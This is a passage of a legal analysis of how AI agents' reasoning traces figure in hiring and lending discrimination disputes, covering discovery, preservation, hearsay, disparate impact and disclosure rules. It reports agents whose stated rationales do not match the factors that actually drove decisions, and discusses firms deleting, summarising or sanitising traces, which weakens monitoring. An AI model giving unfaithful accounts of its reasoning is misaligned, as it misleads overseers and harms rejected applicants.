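Workday did have to produce its EEO-1 reports, in which larger employers tell the EEOC how many people of each race and sex they employ in each job category, along with documents from the federal office that monitors government contractors. Because Workday uses its own AI tools to hire, Beeler found these records relevant to what the company knew about possible demographic disparities. She also observed that even imperfect statistics have "at least some probative value" on disparate impact, according to CDF Labor Law's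 *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026). The filings are fairly imprecise evidence of the software's effect, though, because a company's workforce also reflects who applied and who stayed.

A last request, for applicants' names, became moot because the claimants had said in their subpoenas to other companies that they did not need the names.

The missing customer data may matter a good deal in the next stage. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November Workday asked the court to break up the age collective, arguing that there is no evidence its AI scored the more than 15,000 people who have joined. Much of the evidence on whether the AI scored them is presumably in the customers' accounts. Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software and that each customer switches on and configures the features itself.

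An applicant who sues the prospective employer is in a stronger position, because under contracts like Workday's the employer owns the data and can't easily send her to the vendor for it. A claim of privilege over the traces themselves would also be weak, because the agent wrote them to screen applicants, not to get legal advice.

But suppose the employer's lawyers select 5,000 traces and have an expert count the remarks about family. Under Beeler's reasoning, the selection and the count may be privileged even though the traces are not. The applicant could repeat the count, but she might never learn that the employer had already done it. She would then lose some of the best evidence that the employer knew about unequal treatment and carried on.

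The ruling does not bind other judges, and it depended on how carefully Workday had organised its testing. People who consult a chatbot without a lawyer have less protection. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a criminal defendant used Claude to analyse his own case and then gave the results to his lawyer. The court found that neither attorney-client privilege nor the separate protection for work prepared for litigation applied. In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), a worker who represented herself kept her ChatGPT material private because it reflected her own preparation for the lawsuit. A manager who asks a chatbot about a routine dismissal could not easily claim either protection.

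### When only the provider can read the trace

If the employer uses a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, it may hold the trace only in encrypted form. Rule 34 covers stored data that the responding party can translate into a usable form, but this employer can't decrypt the trace, so the applicant would receive a file that neither side can read.

The claimant could argue that the employer controls the provider's readable copy of the reasoning. This argument would probably fail under the test Beeler used, because customers have no evident right to demand the original reasoning. Some courts elsewhere, including in New York, ask whether a party has the practical ability to get a document. Even there, an employer could reply that the provider doesn't return the original reasoning to anyone.

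The claimant can also subpoena the model's provider under Rule 45, which lets a litigant demand documents from a company outside the lawsuit. The court must protect that company from significant expense, and it may cancel a subpoena that would reveal trade secrets. Providers regard their reasoning traces as commercially valuable because competitors could train models on them. They may also invoke the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what some online services can disclose in civil cases. It is unsettled whether the Act covers an employer's requests to a language model. If it does, the employer's consent would lift the restriction, and some judges have ordered parties to consent.

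Missing records may be a bigger problem than any of these objections. A provider that deletes its logs after 30 days will have nothing left by the time most applicants file a charge, let alone a lawsuit. If the employer has zero data retention, the provider may never have stored the trace.

That leaves the encrypted copy in the employer's files. The applicant could send it to the provider and ask for a readable version, but Rule 45 requires nonparties to produce documents they have, and it is doubtful that this includes decrypting someone else's documents. A judge might find it simpler to order the employer to ask for the readable version, although the provider could refuse.

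Courts have gone further when the provider is itself a defendant. Cen and colleagues recount that in the copyright case *The New York Times* brought against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to keep ChatGPT's output even after users had deleted their chats. That duty ended in September 2025. In January 2026, the court upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed, despite the company's privacy objections. But those outputs could show copying by OpenAI itself, whereas a provider in a hiring case may know nothing about the employer or the job.

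### If the trace has gone

A company must preserve relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. For a rejected applicant, that moment usually comes when the employer receives her complaint or the EEOC charge. Rule 37(e) determines what a court can do if electronic records have disappeared. The court considers these points in order:

1. Did the company have a duty to preserve the record for this lawsuit, and did the record disappear because the company failed to take reasonable steps?
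2. Can the claimant restore or replace it from another source? If so, the rule provides no sanction.
3. Did the loss harm her case? If it did, the court can order measures no greater than necessary to repair the harm, such as letting her tell the jury about the deletion.
4. Did the company intend to deprive her of the evidence? Only then can the court tell jurors to presume that the record was unfavourable, or decide the case against the company.

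An employer that deletes the career-gap trace a week after receiving the charge risks serious sanctions under Rule 37(e). An employer probably doesn't face that risk if it deleted the trace before anyone complained, as part of a routine weekly deletion of all traces. If the employer's software never received the trace, the rule doesn't apply to the employer, because it covers lost records and doesn't require anyone to create them.

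The second step could raise arguments specific to language models. The employer may say it can replace the trace by running the CV through the agent again. A second run is good evidence of how the agent treats women, but it can't show what the agent wrote the first time.

Cen and colleagues warn that a developer may update or withdraw the model version that made the decision, which would prevent an exact rerun. A provider outside the lawsuit generally has no duty to keep an old model running. The applicant's lawyer should therefore write to the employer and the provider early and ask for the model version and settings as well as the text.

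### Duties to keep records

Employers have some record-keeping duties before anyone threatens to sue. None of the main rules mentions reasoning traces by name.

| Rule | What an organisation must keep | For how long | Does it reach traces? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal employment rules under Title VII and the disability statute | Hiring and personnel records that the employer has made or kept | One year, or two for state and local governments; until the dispute ends if someone files a charge | Probably, if the employer has the trace |
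| California's 2025 employment regulations | Application records, and data that goes into or results from an automated decision system | Four years | Very probably, if the employer has the trace |
| Federal credit rules | The application and recorded information used to evaluate it | 25 months for consumer credit | Arguably |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems such as hiring and credit scoring | Automatically generated logs of the system's operation | At least six months | Only if the system's logs include them |

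The gap is clearest in the federal employment rules, which cover records that the employer made or kept. An employer that saves only the score and the stated rationale has arguably kept everything it made. California's regulations are broader because they cover data that results from using the system, which includes a trace. They would still be hard to apply to text that exists only on a provider's servers.

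Breaking one of these rules doesn't automatically lead to sanctions under Rule 37(e), which concerns the duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit. But CDF Labor Law warns that if an employer fails to keep the relevant data, a claimant or an enforcement agency may infer a disparate impact.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically so that people can trace how the systems operate and notice risks. A log entry could serve that purpose by showing that the agent opened a CV, scored it 41 and sent a rejection, without including any reasoning. The supplier and the deployer must each keep the logs they control. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit.

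### Asking for an explanation in Europe

Most EU countries have no equivalent of American discovery, so a rejected applicant there relies more on her right to ask the company for information. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions.

The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had actually used her data to reach the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that it might help to tell her how the outcome would have changed if her personal data had been different,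 which is close to a counterfactual test. If the company claims a trade secret, it has to give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

This right entitles the claimant to an explanation, but not to the reasoning trace itself. A company might not satisfy it by copying out the agent's stated rationale, because the explanation has to describe what really happened and the rationale may not.

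The ordinary right to a copy of one's personal data could cover the trace itself. In *Nowak v. Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the Court held that an examiner's written comments on a candidate's exam answers were the candidate's personal data. "May mean she is starting a family" is a similar comment. A woman rejected in Dublin could therefore request the trace without suing, though the employer may withhold parts whose disclosure would harm other people's rights, including trade secrets. The Court has not ruled on reasoning traces. An employer that can't read the trace would have to request it from the provider, which normally processes the data on the employer's behalf.

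The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies to significant decisions based on high-risk systems, even if a person made the final choice. Like the GDPR's right to an explanation, it doesn't extend to the agent's reasoning trace. British law also lets people request copies of their personal data, and companies that make significant decisions automatically must provide information about those decisions and let people contest them.

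### Is a reasoning trace hearsay?

If the applicant gets the trace, the employer may object that it is hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that its content is true. Courts normally exclude hearsay because the other side can't cross-examine whoever made the statement.

The Federal Rules of Evidence define a statement as something a person asserts, so courts generally hold that a machine's own output isn't hearsay. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a man accused of illegally re-entering the United States said border agents had arrested him on the Mexican side. Prosecutors showed the jury a Google Earth image with a marker at the coordinates an agent had recorded. The Ninth Circuit held that the marker was not hearsay because the program had placed it automatically. It would have been hearsay if a person had placed and labelled it.

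The judge in *Warner* called generative AI programs "tools, not persons", and a court that takes this view has little reason to apply the hearsay rule to their output. This holds even if the output is a sentence about an applicant's family, which looks more like a human assertion than a map marker does.

The remark would probably be admissible even if a judge treated the agent like a person. The applicant wants to prove only that the agent considered whether she was starting a family, not that she was. The rules also allow a party to use statements by the other side's agent or employee about a matter within the scope of that relationship. If the employer argues that the software is like a person making statements, it strengthens the argument that the software is like someone it appointed to screen applicants.

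A person's statement is still that person's statement when an agent copies it into its trace. If the agent copied a recruiter's email saying that the applicant "seemed distracted by her children", the applicant can use the email against the employer, provided the recruiter wrote it as part of her job.

The same rules help employers. A company normally can't offer its own manager's out-of-court statements to prove that it acted fairly, unless an exception applies. If machine text isn't hearsay, the company can offer hundreds of traces that mention only work experience. The hearsay rule then wouldn't exclude unreliable traces offered by either side.

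### Authenticity, expert evidence and prejudice

The applicant must also authenticate the trace, which means giving the jury enough evidence to find that the document is what she claims it is. An engineer could testify about how the system stores its records, or certify this in writing. That would establish that the model wrote these words about this applicant on this date, but she would need further evidence to show that the words describe why the model rejected her.

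A reasoning summary is harder to use because a party who wants to prove a document's contents normally has to produce the original, and a summary written by a second model isn't the original. The rules make an exception if the original has disappeared without bad faith on that party's part or can't be obtained through any court process. The claimant might get the summary admitted on the ground that the provider's copy is out of reach, but the employer could then tell the jury that the crucial phrase came from the summariser.

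Explaining what a trace proves will usually take an expert. Rule 702 requires the side that calls an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Judges often ask whether anyone has tested the method and how often it is wrong. An expert who only reads the trace and concludes that the agent rejected the applicant because she is a woman can't answer those questions. An expert who has rerun her CV under different names, and measured how often this agent mentions family when sex makes no difference to its decision, has a much better chance of answering them. The employer's expert must meet the same standard, and citing error rates for exam questions with planted hints would do little to meet it.

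A party might try to avoid Rule 702 by offering a machine's output without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would prevent this by applying Rule 702's reliability standard to the output whenever a witness giving the same evidence would have to meet it. The proposal exempts simple scientific instruments.

An advisory committee of the federal courts published the proposal in August 2025, and public comment closed in February 2026. It is not in force, and under the normal timetable it could not take effect before December 2027. It also might not apply to every trace. An applicant who uses the agent's text to prove what caused her rejection is arguably offering it as a kind of expert opinion. She isn't doing so if she wants to show only that her file contained a warning. The same question would arise if an employer offered a trace with no sign of bias as proof of fairness.

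The employer's last objection is likely to rest on Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice or of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as evidence. Jurors may read "may mean she is starting a family" as a confession. In the invented figures, the remark made it only slightly more likely than not that sex had counted against her, but a juror who has never heard of faithfulness could easily assume this was nearly certain. Because the remark still has value as evidence, a judge would probably admit it and let the employer's expert explain its limits, perhaps with an instruction to the jury. The case for exclusion would be stronger if the agent mentioned family in almost every woman's file.

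Traces about other applicants raise a similar question. In *Sprint v. Mendelsohn* (2008), a worker who said she had lost her job because of her age wanted five former colleagues to testify that other supervisors had discriminated against them. The Supreme Court held that such evidence is neither always admissible nor always inadmissible. Its relevance depends on how closely it relates to the claimant's circumstances and theory of the case. Sprint could argue that the colleagues' cases were different because different supervisors had made the decisions, but an employer that used the same model with the same instructions to assess every applicant would find that argument much harder to make.

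## How much does the reasoning matter where the law does not require intent?

The woman with the career gap could avoid most of the dispute over motive by bringing a disparate impact claim, which is based on how often the agent rejects women compared with men. In principle, she could win without reading any of the agent's reasoning. The reasoning can still help her, mainly by suggesting which criterion to test.

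### Which practice causes the disparity?

Title VII requires her to identify a particular employment practice and show that it causes the disparity. Suppose the agent treats men and women with the same career gap alike. It gives interviews to 32% of applicants without a gap and 8% of those with one. One man in ten has a gap, and four women in ten do. (These figures are invented too.) The interview rates are then:

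men: 0.9 × 32% + 0.1 × 8% = 29.6%

women: 0.6 × 32% + 0.4 × 8% = 22.4%

The women's rate is about 76% of the men's. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 80% as a sign of adverse impact, although courts also consider whether chance could explain the difference. This agent would also reject her CV under a man's name, so rerunning it that way would reveal nothing. She has the start of a disparate impact claim, though not a disparate treatment claim.

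She can't tell from the two interview rates that career gaps are responsible, but she might be able to from the traces. If many traces mention gaps, her expert can sort the applicants by whether they have one, and will find that men and women without gaps do equally well. The traces don't have to be faithful for this, because the expert uses the decisions to check whether gaps explain the difference. Without the traces, the expert would have to guess which of dozens of features to examine.

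Title VII lets her challenge the whole decision process as one practice if its elements "are not capable of separation for analysis". That seems to describe a language model that reads a CV and produces a score. In *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making in Employment*, Alcorn (2026) wants courts to treat the algorithmic system as the practice where the facts warrant it. Detailed traces could make that challenge harder, because the employer could point to the criteria listed in them and argue that she must show which one caused the disparity. She could reply that the criteria in a trace may not be the ones that affected the model's score.

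Equal overall results don't always protect the employer. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black candidates for promotion failed a written test more often than white candidates, but the state then promoted a larger share of its Black candidates overall. The Supreme Court held that the final totals were no defence against claims by the people the test had excluded. An agent that generally favours women but screens out applicants with long career gaps could produce similar totals, and its traces might be the first sign of the barrier. But *Teal* concerned a pass-or-fail test, and a court might not extend it to one of many factors in a score.

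### Was the criterion related to the job?

The burden now moves to the employer, which would probably say that recent experience predicts good work. The phrase "may mean she is starting a family" in the agent's reasoning undercuts that explanation, because an applicant's family plans are not a qualification for an analyst's job. Traces could also show that the agent marked down applicants who had kept their skills current through freelance work during the gap.

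The employer might offer thousands of traces in which the agent carefully compares applicants' experience with the job advertisement. These would show that the agent wrote about relevant experience, but not that its scores predict who will do the job well. Employers have usually proved this with a validation study, which compares people's scores with their later performance. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court rejected a study that had measured performance by supervisors' vague rankings of their staff. An agent's remarks about applicants are weaker evidence than that study, since nobody has compared them with any measure of performance.

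### Was there a less discriminatory alternative?

Even if the employer justifies the practice, the claimant can propose a less discriminatory alternative. If career gaps appear in the trace, an obvious alternative is to tell the agent to ignore them. Her expert could rerun last year's applications with that instruction and count the interviews again.

The expert should compare the agent's decisions rather than its reasoning traces. Karvonen and Marks found that warnings against discrimination did not reliably remove differences between groups. An instruction to ignore employment gaps might likewise stop the agent from mentioning them without stopping it from considering them. Deleting the dates from every CV would work more reliably, but then the agent couldn't tell whether an applicant's experience was recent, which the employer may have a good reason to care about.

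She also has to show that the employer refused to adopt the alternative. An email in which a manager rejected fairer instructions would be better evidence of this than anything the agent wrote.

### Are agents consistent enough to test?

In *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, Kim and Eisler (2026) argue that algorithms have made disparate impact easier to prove, though many legal scholars think they have made it harder. They describe an algorithm as consistent, because it applies the same criteria to everyone, and replicable, because an expert can run it again with altered inputs. They also call it "flat", meaning that it is a single process without the moods, loyalties and office culture that influence a manager. They conclude that a claimant can measure the disparity cleanly and test the employer's justification and any alternative. In their view, the algorithm's internal workings don't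 matter, because the law compares only inputs and outputs.

Kim and Eisler's premise of consistency needs qualifying for language models, which they concede may answer the same question differently on different occasions. But they say a model draws its answers from a fixed distribution, so the pattern across many people stays stable. They cite a study that had language models evaluate about 361,000 CVs and found consistent racial and gender disparities.

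This is right for a large employer. With 2,000 male and 2,000 female applicants, the difference between 29.6% and 22.4% is about five times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. With 100 of each, the difference is only 1.2 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance. Running each CV many times would remove the model's own randomness from the comparison, but not the chance variation in which 200 people applied.

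The distribution also stays fixed only while the model, instructions and tools stay the same. If the provider replaces the model in March and the employer rewrites the instructions in June, a year of applications will mix results from several systems. An expert who separates them gets cleaner comparisons but smaller groups. If the agent compares applicants with one another, its assessment of one CV can also depend on the other CVs in the batch and their order.

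An agent can vary its procedure as well as its wording. It might look up one applicant's former employer and not another's, or stress career gaps in one trace and spreadsheet skills in the next. An employer could compare this variation to *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), in which the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together over pay and promotion. Wal-Mart had left those decisions to local managers, and the Court found no common way in which they used their discretion.

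The comparison with Wal-Mart is weak where one employer runs one model with one set of instructions, because the model and instructions are the common element that Wal-Mart's managers lacked. Kim and Eisler note that the court in *Mobley v. Workday* called the company's recommendation system a "unified policy" when it let the age claim proceed as a collective action. The comparison is stronger for a vendor whose customers all configure the product differently. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, adding a description of the company was enough to create a racial gap, so a test of one customer's agent may reveal little about another's.

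There are fewer successful lawsuits than one would expect if algorithms are easy to test. Kim and Eisler say claimants lack information, since applicants often don't know that an algorithm screened them and see only their own result. They propose letting testers submit fictitious applications, making employers report outcomes by protected group, and giving regulators a right to see aggregate results. None of these proposals depends on reasoning traces, which their essay mentions only as incomplete representations of a model's reasoning.

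Alcorn is more pessimistic about the existing law. He argues that opacity makes causation hard to prove, that handing decisions to vendors diffuses liability, and that trade secrets block proof of better alternatives. He would make employers disclose more once a claimant shows a significant disparity. The Workday case supports him on disclosure, because the applicants knew whose software had screened them and still could not get the customers' data. That is a reason to doubt Kim and Eisler, who treat disputes over discovery as secondary.

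### The federal retreat

The federal government has been abandoning disparate impact. Banks and colleagues trace the change to an April 2025 executive order that directed agencies to eliminate the use of disparate impact "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible".

| Date | Action | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2025 | Executive Order 14281 tells agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority and reconsider pending cases | Federal agencies |
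| 10 December 2025 | The Justice Department removes disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money | The department, in dealing with the organisations it funds |
| 22 April 2026, in force from 21 July | The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removes disparate impact from the credit regulations | Lenders and regulators, unless a court sets the rule aside |
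| 9 June 2026 | The Office of Legal Counsel finds the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines unconstitutional | The executive branch |
| 12 June 2026 | The Office of Legal Counsel concludes that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers only intentional discrimination | The executive branch |

None of this repeals a statute, and the two opinions do not bind courts. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so the woman with the career gap can still sue on that basis. The Supreme Court has also recognised disparate impact claims under the age discrimination statute, in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), and under the Fair Housing Act, in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities* (2015).

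The retreat matters most where claimants depend on agencies. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private individuals can't bring disparate impact claims under Title VI. Once the Justice Department dropped its disparate impact rule, people harmed by software at an organisation the department funds could no longer ask it to bring such a claim for them. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the department and the EEOC have also stopped using disparate impact in their civil rights cases. Rejected applicants can still sue, but they have to pay for the statistical evidence themselves.

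Courts could eventually adopt the government's reasoning. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), disparate impact survives only as a way of finding practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. The opinion relies heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais*, an April 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court narrowed the Voting Rights Act in a similar way. Under this reading:

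- selection procedures such as aptitude tests and background checks are presumptively job-related, and an employer needs only a rational business reason for a practice;
- the claimant has to show from the outset that the particular practice caused the disparity;
- she also has to prove that an alternative would work equally well, taking account of its cost.

A rule against long career gaps would probably pass, since recent experience is plausibly relevant to most jobs. The trace would then matter much more, because the remark about starting a family would help show that the agent was reacting to something other than recent experience. The opinion does not cover the age statute, so it does not affect the age claim against Workday.

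Claimants are most exposed in credit, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows disparate impact claims. Fair housing groups and two companies that test lending models for bias sued over the new credit rule in May 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) notes that they did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a second lawsuit, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed on 29 October.

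Even if the challengers win, the Act protects lenders that relied in good faith on an official rule, including one a court later strikes down. But home loans also fall under the Fair Housing Act. According to the law firm Baker Donelson, the housing department has said it will let the courts decide the scope of disparate impact under that Act.

### Why evidence of intent is now worth more

Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau told Congress it was now looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Lenders rarely create such evidence, but an agent that writes "probably a woman, may stop working" in a loan file might have done so. A borrower who once would have needed only statistics therefore now has a strong reason to ask for the agent's reasoning traces.

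The test may also have become stricter. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) concludes that the protected trait must be a "conscious factor" in the lender's decision. A lender could reply that software isn't conscious of anything, and that no employee knew what the agent had written.

But the opinion also assumes that a decision made without taking account of a trait would come out the same way if the trait were different. Claude Sonnet 4's decision on the janitor Andre Thompson's loan changed with his ethnicity. If that difference persists over many runs, the borrower can argue from this assumption that the model must have taken account of ethnicity, even though its reasoning mentioned only his income. The opinion does not address software that reacts to a trait without anyone at the company knowing.

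It does accept that a lender discriminates intentionally if it chooses a neutral criterion because it expects the criterion to correlate with a protected trait. The lender's instructions to the agent might reveal that reason.

### State laws that still cover effects

Some states have moved in the opposite direction. New York amended its Human Rights Law on 19 December 2025 to make explicit that a job practice can be discriminatory because of its effect, whatever the motive. Hall writes in *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* that this largely codifies what the state's courts already allowed. The amendment covers a practice that "actually or predictably" results in a disparate impact, so an employer's own tests could be important evidence.

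New York City already requires employers to audit certain automated hiring tools for bias and publish the results, though it does not require them to act on what they find. Hall warns that claimants could use the published audit data to support a disparate impact claim against the employer under the state law.

Illinois forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against employees on the basis of a protected trait. Connecticut's 2026 legislation is narrower. The claimant still has to prove discrimination, but the employer can't defend against the complaint by arguing that an automated tool made the decision. The government's lawyers tried that argument with ChatGPT in the humanities grants case.

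Colorado went furthest, with a 2024 AI Act that would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful differences in impact. In April 2026, before the Act took effect, xAI challenged it in federal court, and the Justice Department joined the case. The legislature replaced the Act in May. The new statute, due to take effect in January 2027, drops the general duty of care and focuses on notice, explanations after adverse decisions and human review. Colorado's ordinary discrimination law still applies.

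American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states that keep strict rules for lending. The federal government may try to override some state laws. Bains's *When Machines Discriminate* describes a December 2025 executive order directing agencies to argue that existing federal law displaces state regulation of AI. The order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, so those arguments have to succeed in court.

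### Direct discrimination in Britain

Direct discrimination, the British equivalent of disparate treatment, does not require a discriminatory motive. In 1985 Peter James and his wife, both aged 61, went to a council swimming pool in Eastleigh. She got in free and he paid 75p, because the council let people swim free once they reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The council only wanted to help pensioners. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the House of Lords ruled for him by three votes to two. The majority asked whether he would have received the same treatment as his wife but for his sex.

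On that test, rerunning the agent with a man's name nearly answers the legal question, and the trace is mainly supporting evidence. But the rule in *James* used a criterion that itself depended on sex. Where the reason for a decision is not obvious, British courts look at the decision-maker's mental processes, including unconscious ones. An agent that reacts differently to men's and women's CVs has no written rule for the court to inspect, and it may have no mental processes either.

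*Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), by Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth, argues that some common forms of algorithmic bias are direct discrimination, although algorithmic bias is usually treated as indirect discrimination, the British counterpart of disparate impact. The distinction matters because an employer can justify indirect discrimination as a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim, but generally can't justify direct discrimination unless the trait is age. If an agent marked down women but not men for career gaps, the employer could not defend this by proving that the agent's predictions were accurate.

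The claimant would still have to show that the agent treats men's gaps differently. If it does, she has a good argument for direct discrimination under *James*, though no senior British court has yet applied the case to a language model.

Once the claimant establishes facts from which a tribunal could infer discrimination, the employer loses unless it proves that it did not discriminate. The remark about starting a family, together with a rerun, would probably be enough to shift the burden of proof. The employer would then have to show that her sex played no significant part in the decision. A reasoning trace that mentions only experience would be weak evidence of that, because models often leave out traits that affected their decisions.

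A claim is more complicated when a human recruiter makes the decision using the agent's score. In *CLFIS v Reynolds* (2015), the Court of Appeal held that a manager who innocently relies on a colleague's biased report does not discriminate by acting on it. The claimant has to challenge the report as a separate act. If a recruiter rejects a woman based on the agent's score, she should therefore challenge the score as well as the rejection.

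A woman claiming indirect discrimination would not have to explain why the agent disadvantages women. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older and ethnic minority candidates passed a civil service test less often than others, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court held that they did not have to prove the reason. The employer can still try to justify the practice, but it may need to understand how the agent works to do so.

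### Direct discrimination in EU law

EU law does not require fault either. Elisabeth Dekker was the best candidate for a job at a Dutch youth training centre, but the centre turned her down because she was pregnant and its insurer would not cover the cost of her leave. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court of Justice held that this was direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused a job because of pregnancy. It also held that the centre's liability could not depend on fault. An employer whose agent rejected an applicant because it expected her to become pregnant could hardly escape liability by saying that no employee had intended it. It would be harder to establish that the agent's guess that she might start a family caused the rejection.

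In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court also held that if a pay system is completely opaque and women earn less on average, the employer has to prove that the system does not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), it held that a rejected applicant had no right to know whom the company had hired, but that the company's refusal to give her any information could count towards shifting the burden of proof to the employer. Withholding an agent's reasoning could count against an employer in the same way.

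### Reasons for refusing credit

Under American credit law, a lender that refuses a loan must tell the borrower the specific reasons, or tell her that she can ask for them. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on this rule, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender can therefore break the law by giving the wrong reasons, even if it did not intend to discriminate and treated everyone equally.

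The commentary distinguishes between two kinds of lending decision, and in neither can the lender give a reason that merely sounds sensible. If a scoring system refuses the loan, the lender must take its reasons from the factors the system scored and cannot leave out a principal one. If the decision is "judgmental", the reasons must relate to what "the person making the decision" actually reviewed. The regulation treats any method that is not a statistically sound scoring system as judgmental. That probably includes a language model that reads bank statements and forms an overall view, although the commentary evidently assumes a human reader.

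A lender that relies on an unfaithful rationale could easily break this rule. Suppose an agent refuses a loan and writes "insufficient income", and the lender copies that into its letter. The borrower's income is low, but when an expert reruns the application with a higher income, the agent still refuses. It approves the loan once the expert removes a recent change of address. Income was then probably not a principal reason for the refusal, which would make the letter inaccurate. That inaccuracy would itself violate the rule, whereas a claimant in an employment case would have to argue from the inaccurate reason to a discriminatory one.

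The rule has a significant gap, because the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the borrower. Andre Thompson's letter could have listed only "income", and he would have assumed that he earned too little, when the model had flagged his income as suspiciously high. If his ethnicity also affected the refusal, an accurate list of principal reasons might have to include it, and the lender would be admitting discrimination. It could comply with both the disclosure rule and the ban on discrimination only by changing the decision.

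The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned lenders using AI that they could not rely on the reasons listed in the bureau's sample forms if those reasons did not accurately identify why they had refused an applicant. The bureau withdrew this circular, and an earlier one on complex algorithms, on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). The duty to give accurate reasons survives because it comes from the statute and the regulation, and borrowers can still sue to enforce it.

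A lender might defend an inaccurate letter as an inadvertent error. The regulation excuses mechanical, electronic and clerical mistakes, but only if the lender had procedures reasonably adapted to avoid them. A lender that had never checked whether its agent's stated reasons matched its decisions would struggle to meet that condition. It could check this without access to the trace, by rerunning the application with the factor named in the letter changed and seeing whether the agent still refuses the loan.

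## Does legal exposure push firms to hide or shorten reasoning?

An employer may have more to lose than to gain from its agent's reasoning traces. The remark about starting a family could decide the case against the employer, while a trace that mentions only work experience would help very little. Even an employer that wants to treat women fairly has reason to worry, because in the invented figures almost half of the remarks about family came from cases where sex made no difference.

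Firms can respond to legal exposure in four ways. The last column of the table shows whether someone has openly given lawsuits as the reason for a response, or whether the response would reduce legal exposure but the motive is a guess.

| Response | Who can do it | Main cost | Evidence of a legal motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not generating a trace | The deployer or vendor, if the model allows it | Worse results on complex tasks | Inferred |
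| Not keeping the trace | Whoever receives it | Less evidence for fixing faults and for defending a lawsuit | Documented, as published advice |
| Showing only a summary | The model provider | Customers cannot check the original | Inferred; providers give other reasons |
| Making the text inoffensive | The provider through training, the deployer through instructions | The trace becomes less useful for monitoring | Inferred |

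### Switching the reasoning off

Customers can switch reasoning off on some models but not on others. Anthropic allows it on Claude Haiku 5.5, except at the two highest effort settings, but not on Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2. The lowest setting on Claude Sonnet 5.5 removes the reasoning at the start but keeps the progress updates between actions. Google Cloud offers a "minimal" level of reasoning on some Gemini models but not on Gemini 4. OpenAI's newest models also always reason. An employer that wants no trace therefore generally has to choose a smaller or older model.

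That may do little harm in a first pass over CVs, which is mostly recognition. It is riskier for an agent that uses tools. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 5 occasionally writes a tool request as ordinary text when reasoning is off, and that Haiku 5.5 can skip a tool it needs if the customer also wants the answer in a structured format. A screening agent might then score an applicant without opening her covering letter.

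Switching reasoning off could also make decisions less fair. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, reasoning before answering sometimes removed a racial gap in interview rates. An employer that switched reasoning off to avoid leaving traces could therefore face a disparate impact claim.

Speed and price are enough to explain why many firms use little reasoning. Google Cloud recommends its low reasoning setting for simple, high-volume tasks, and CV screening fits that description. A court therefore couldn't infer from a missing trace that the employer feared a lawsuit. A memo from the employer's lawyers might show the motive, but attorney-client privilege would probably protect it.

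### Deleting the reasoning and keeping the actions

An engineering blog gives the clearest statement of a legal motive. In tianpan.co's *Your Agent Transcripts Are Discoverable, and Legal Never Signed Off*, the advice to companies is to assume that an opposing lawyer can obtain every trace they keep, and to store the reasoning separately from the record of what the agent did. It suggests these periods:

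- a year or more for the log of actions, which can show that the company took reasonable care;
- 90 days to a year for prompts and final answers;
- three to seven years for regulated work such as finance and healthcare;
- the shortest period the company can manage, probably a few weeks, for the reasoning itself.

The blog focuses mainly on the risk from text about options that the agent considered and rejected. In its example, an agent suspects a customer of exploiting the refund policy, considers denying the claim, decides that this might be unfair and passes the case to a person. An engineer would see this as a working safeguard, but a lawyer could read the jury only the part where the agent suspects the customer and considers denying the claim.

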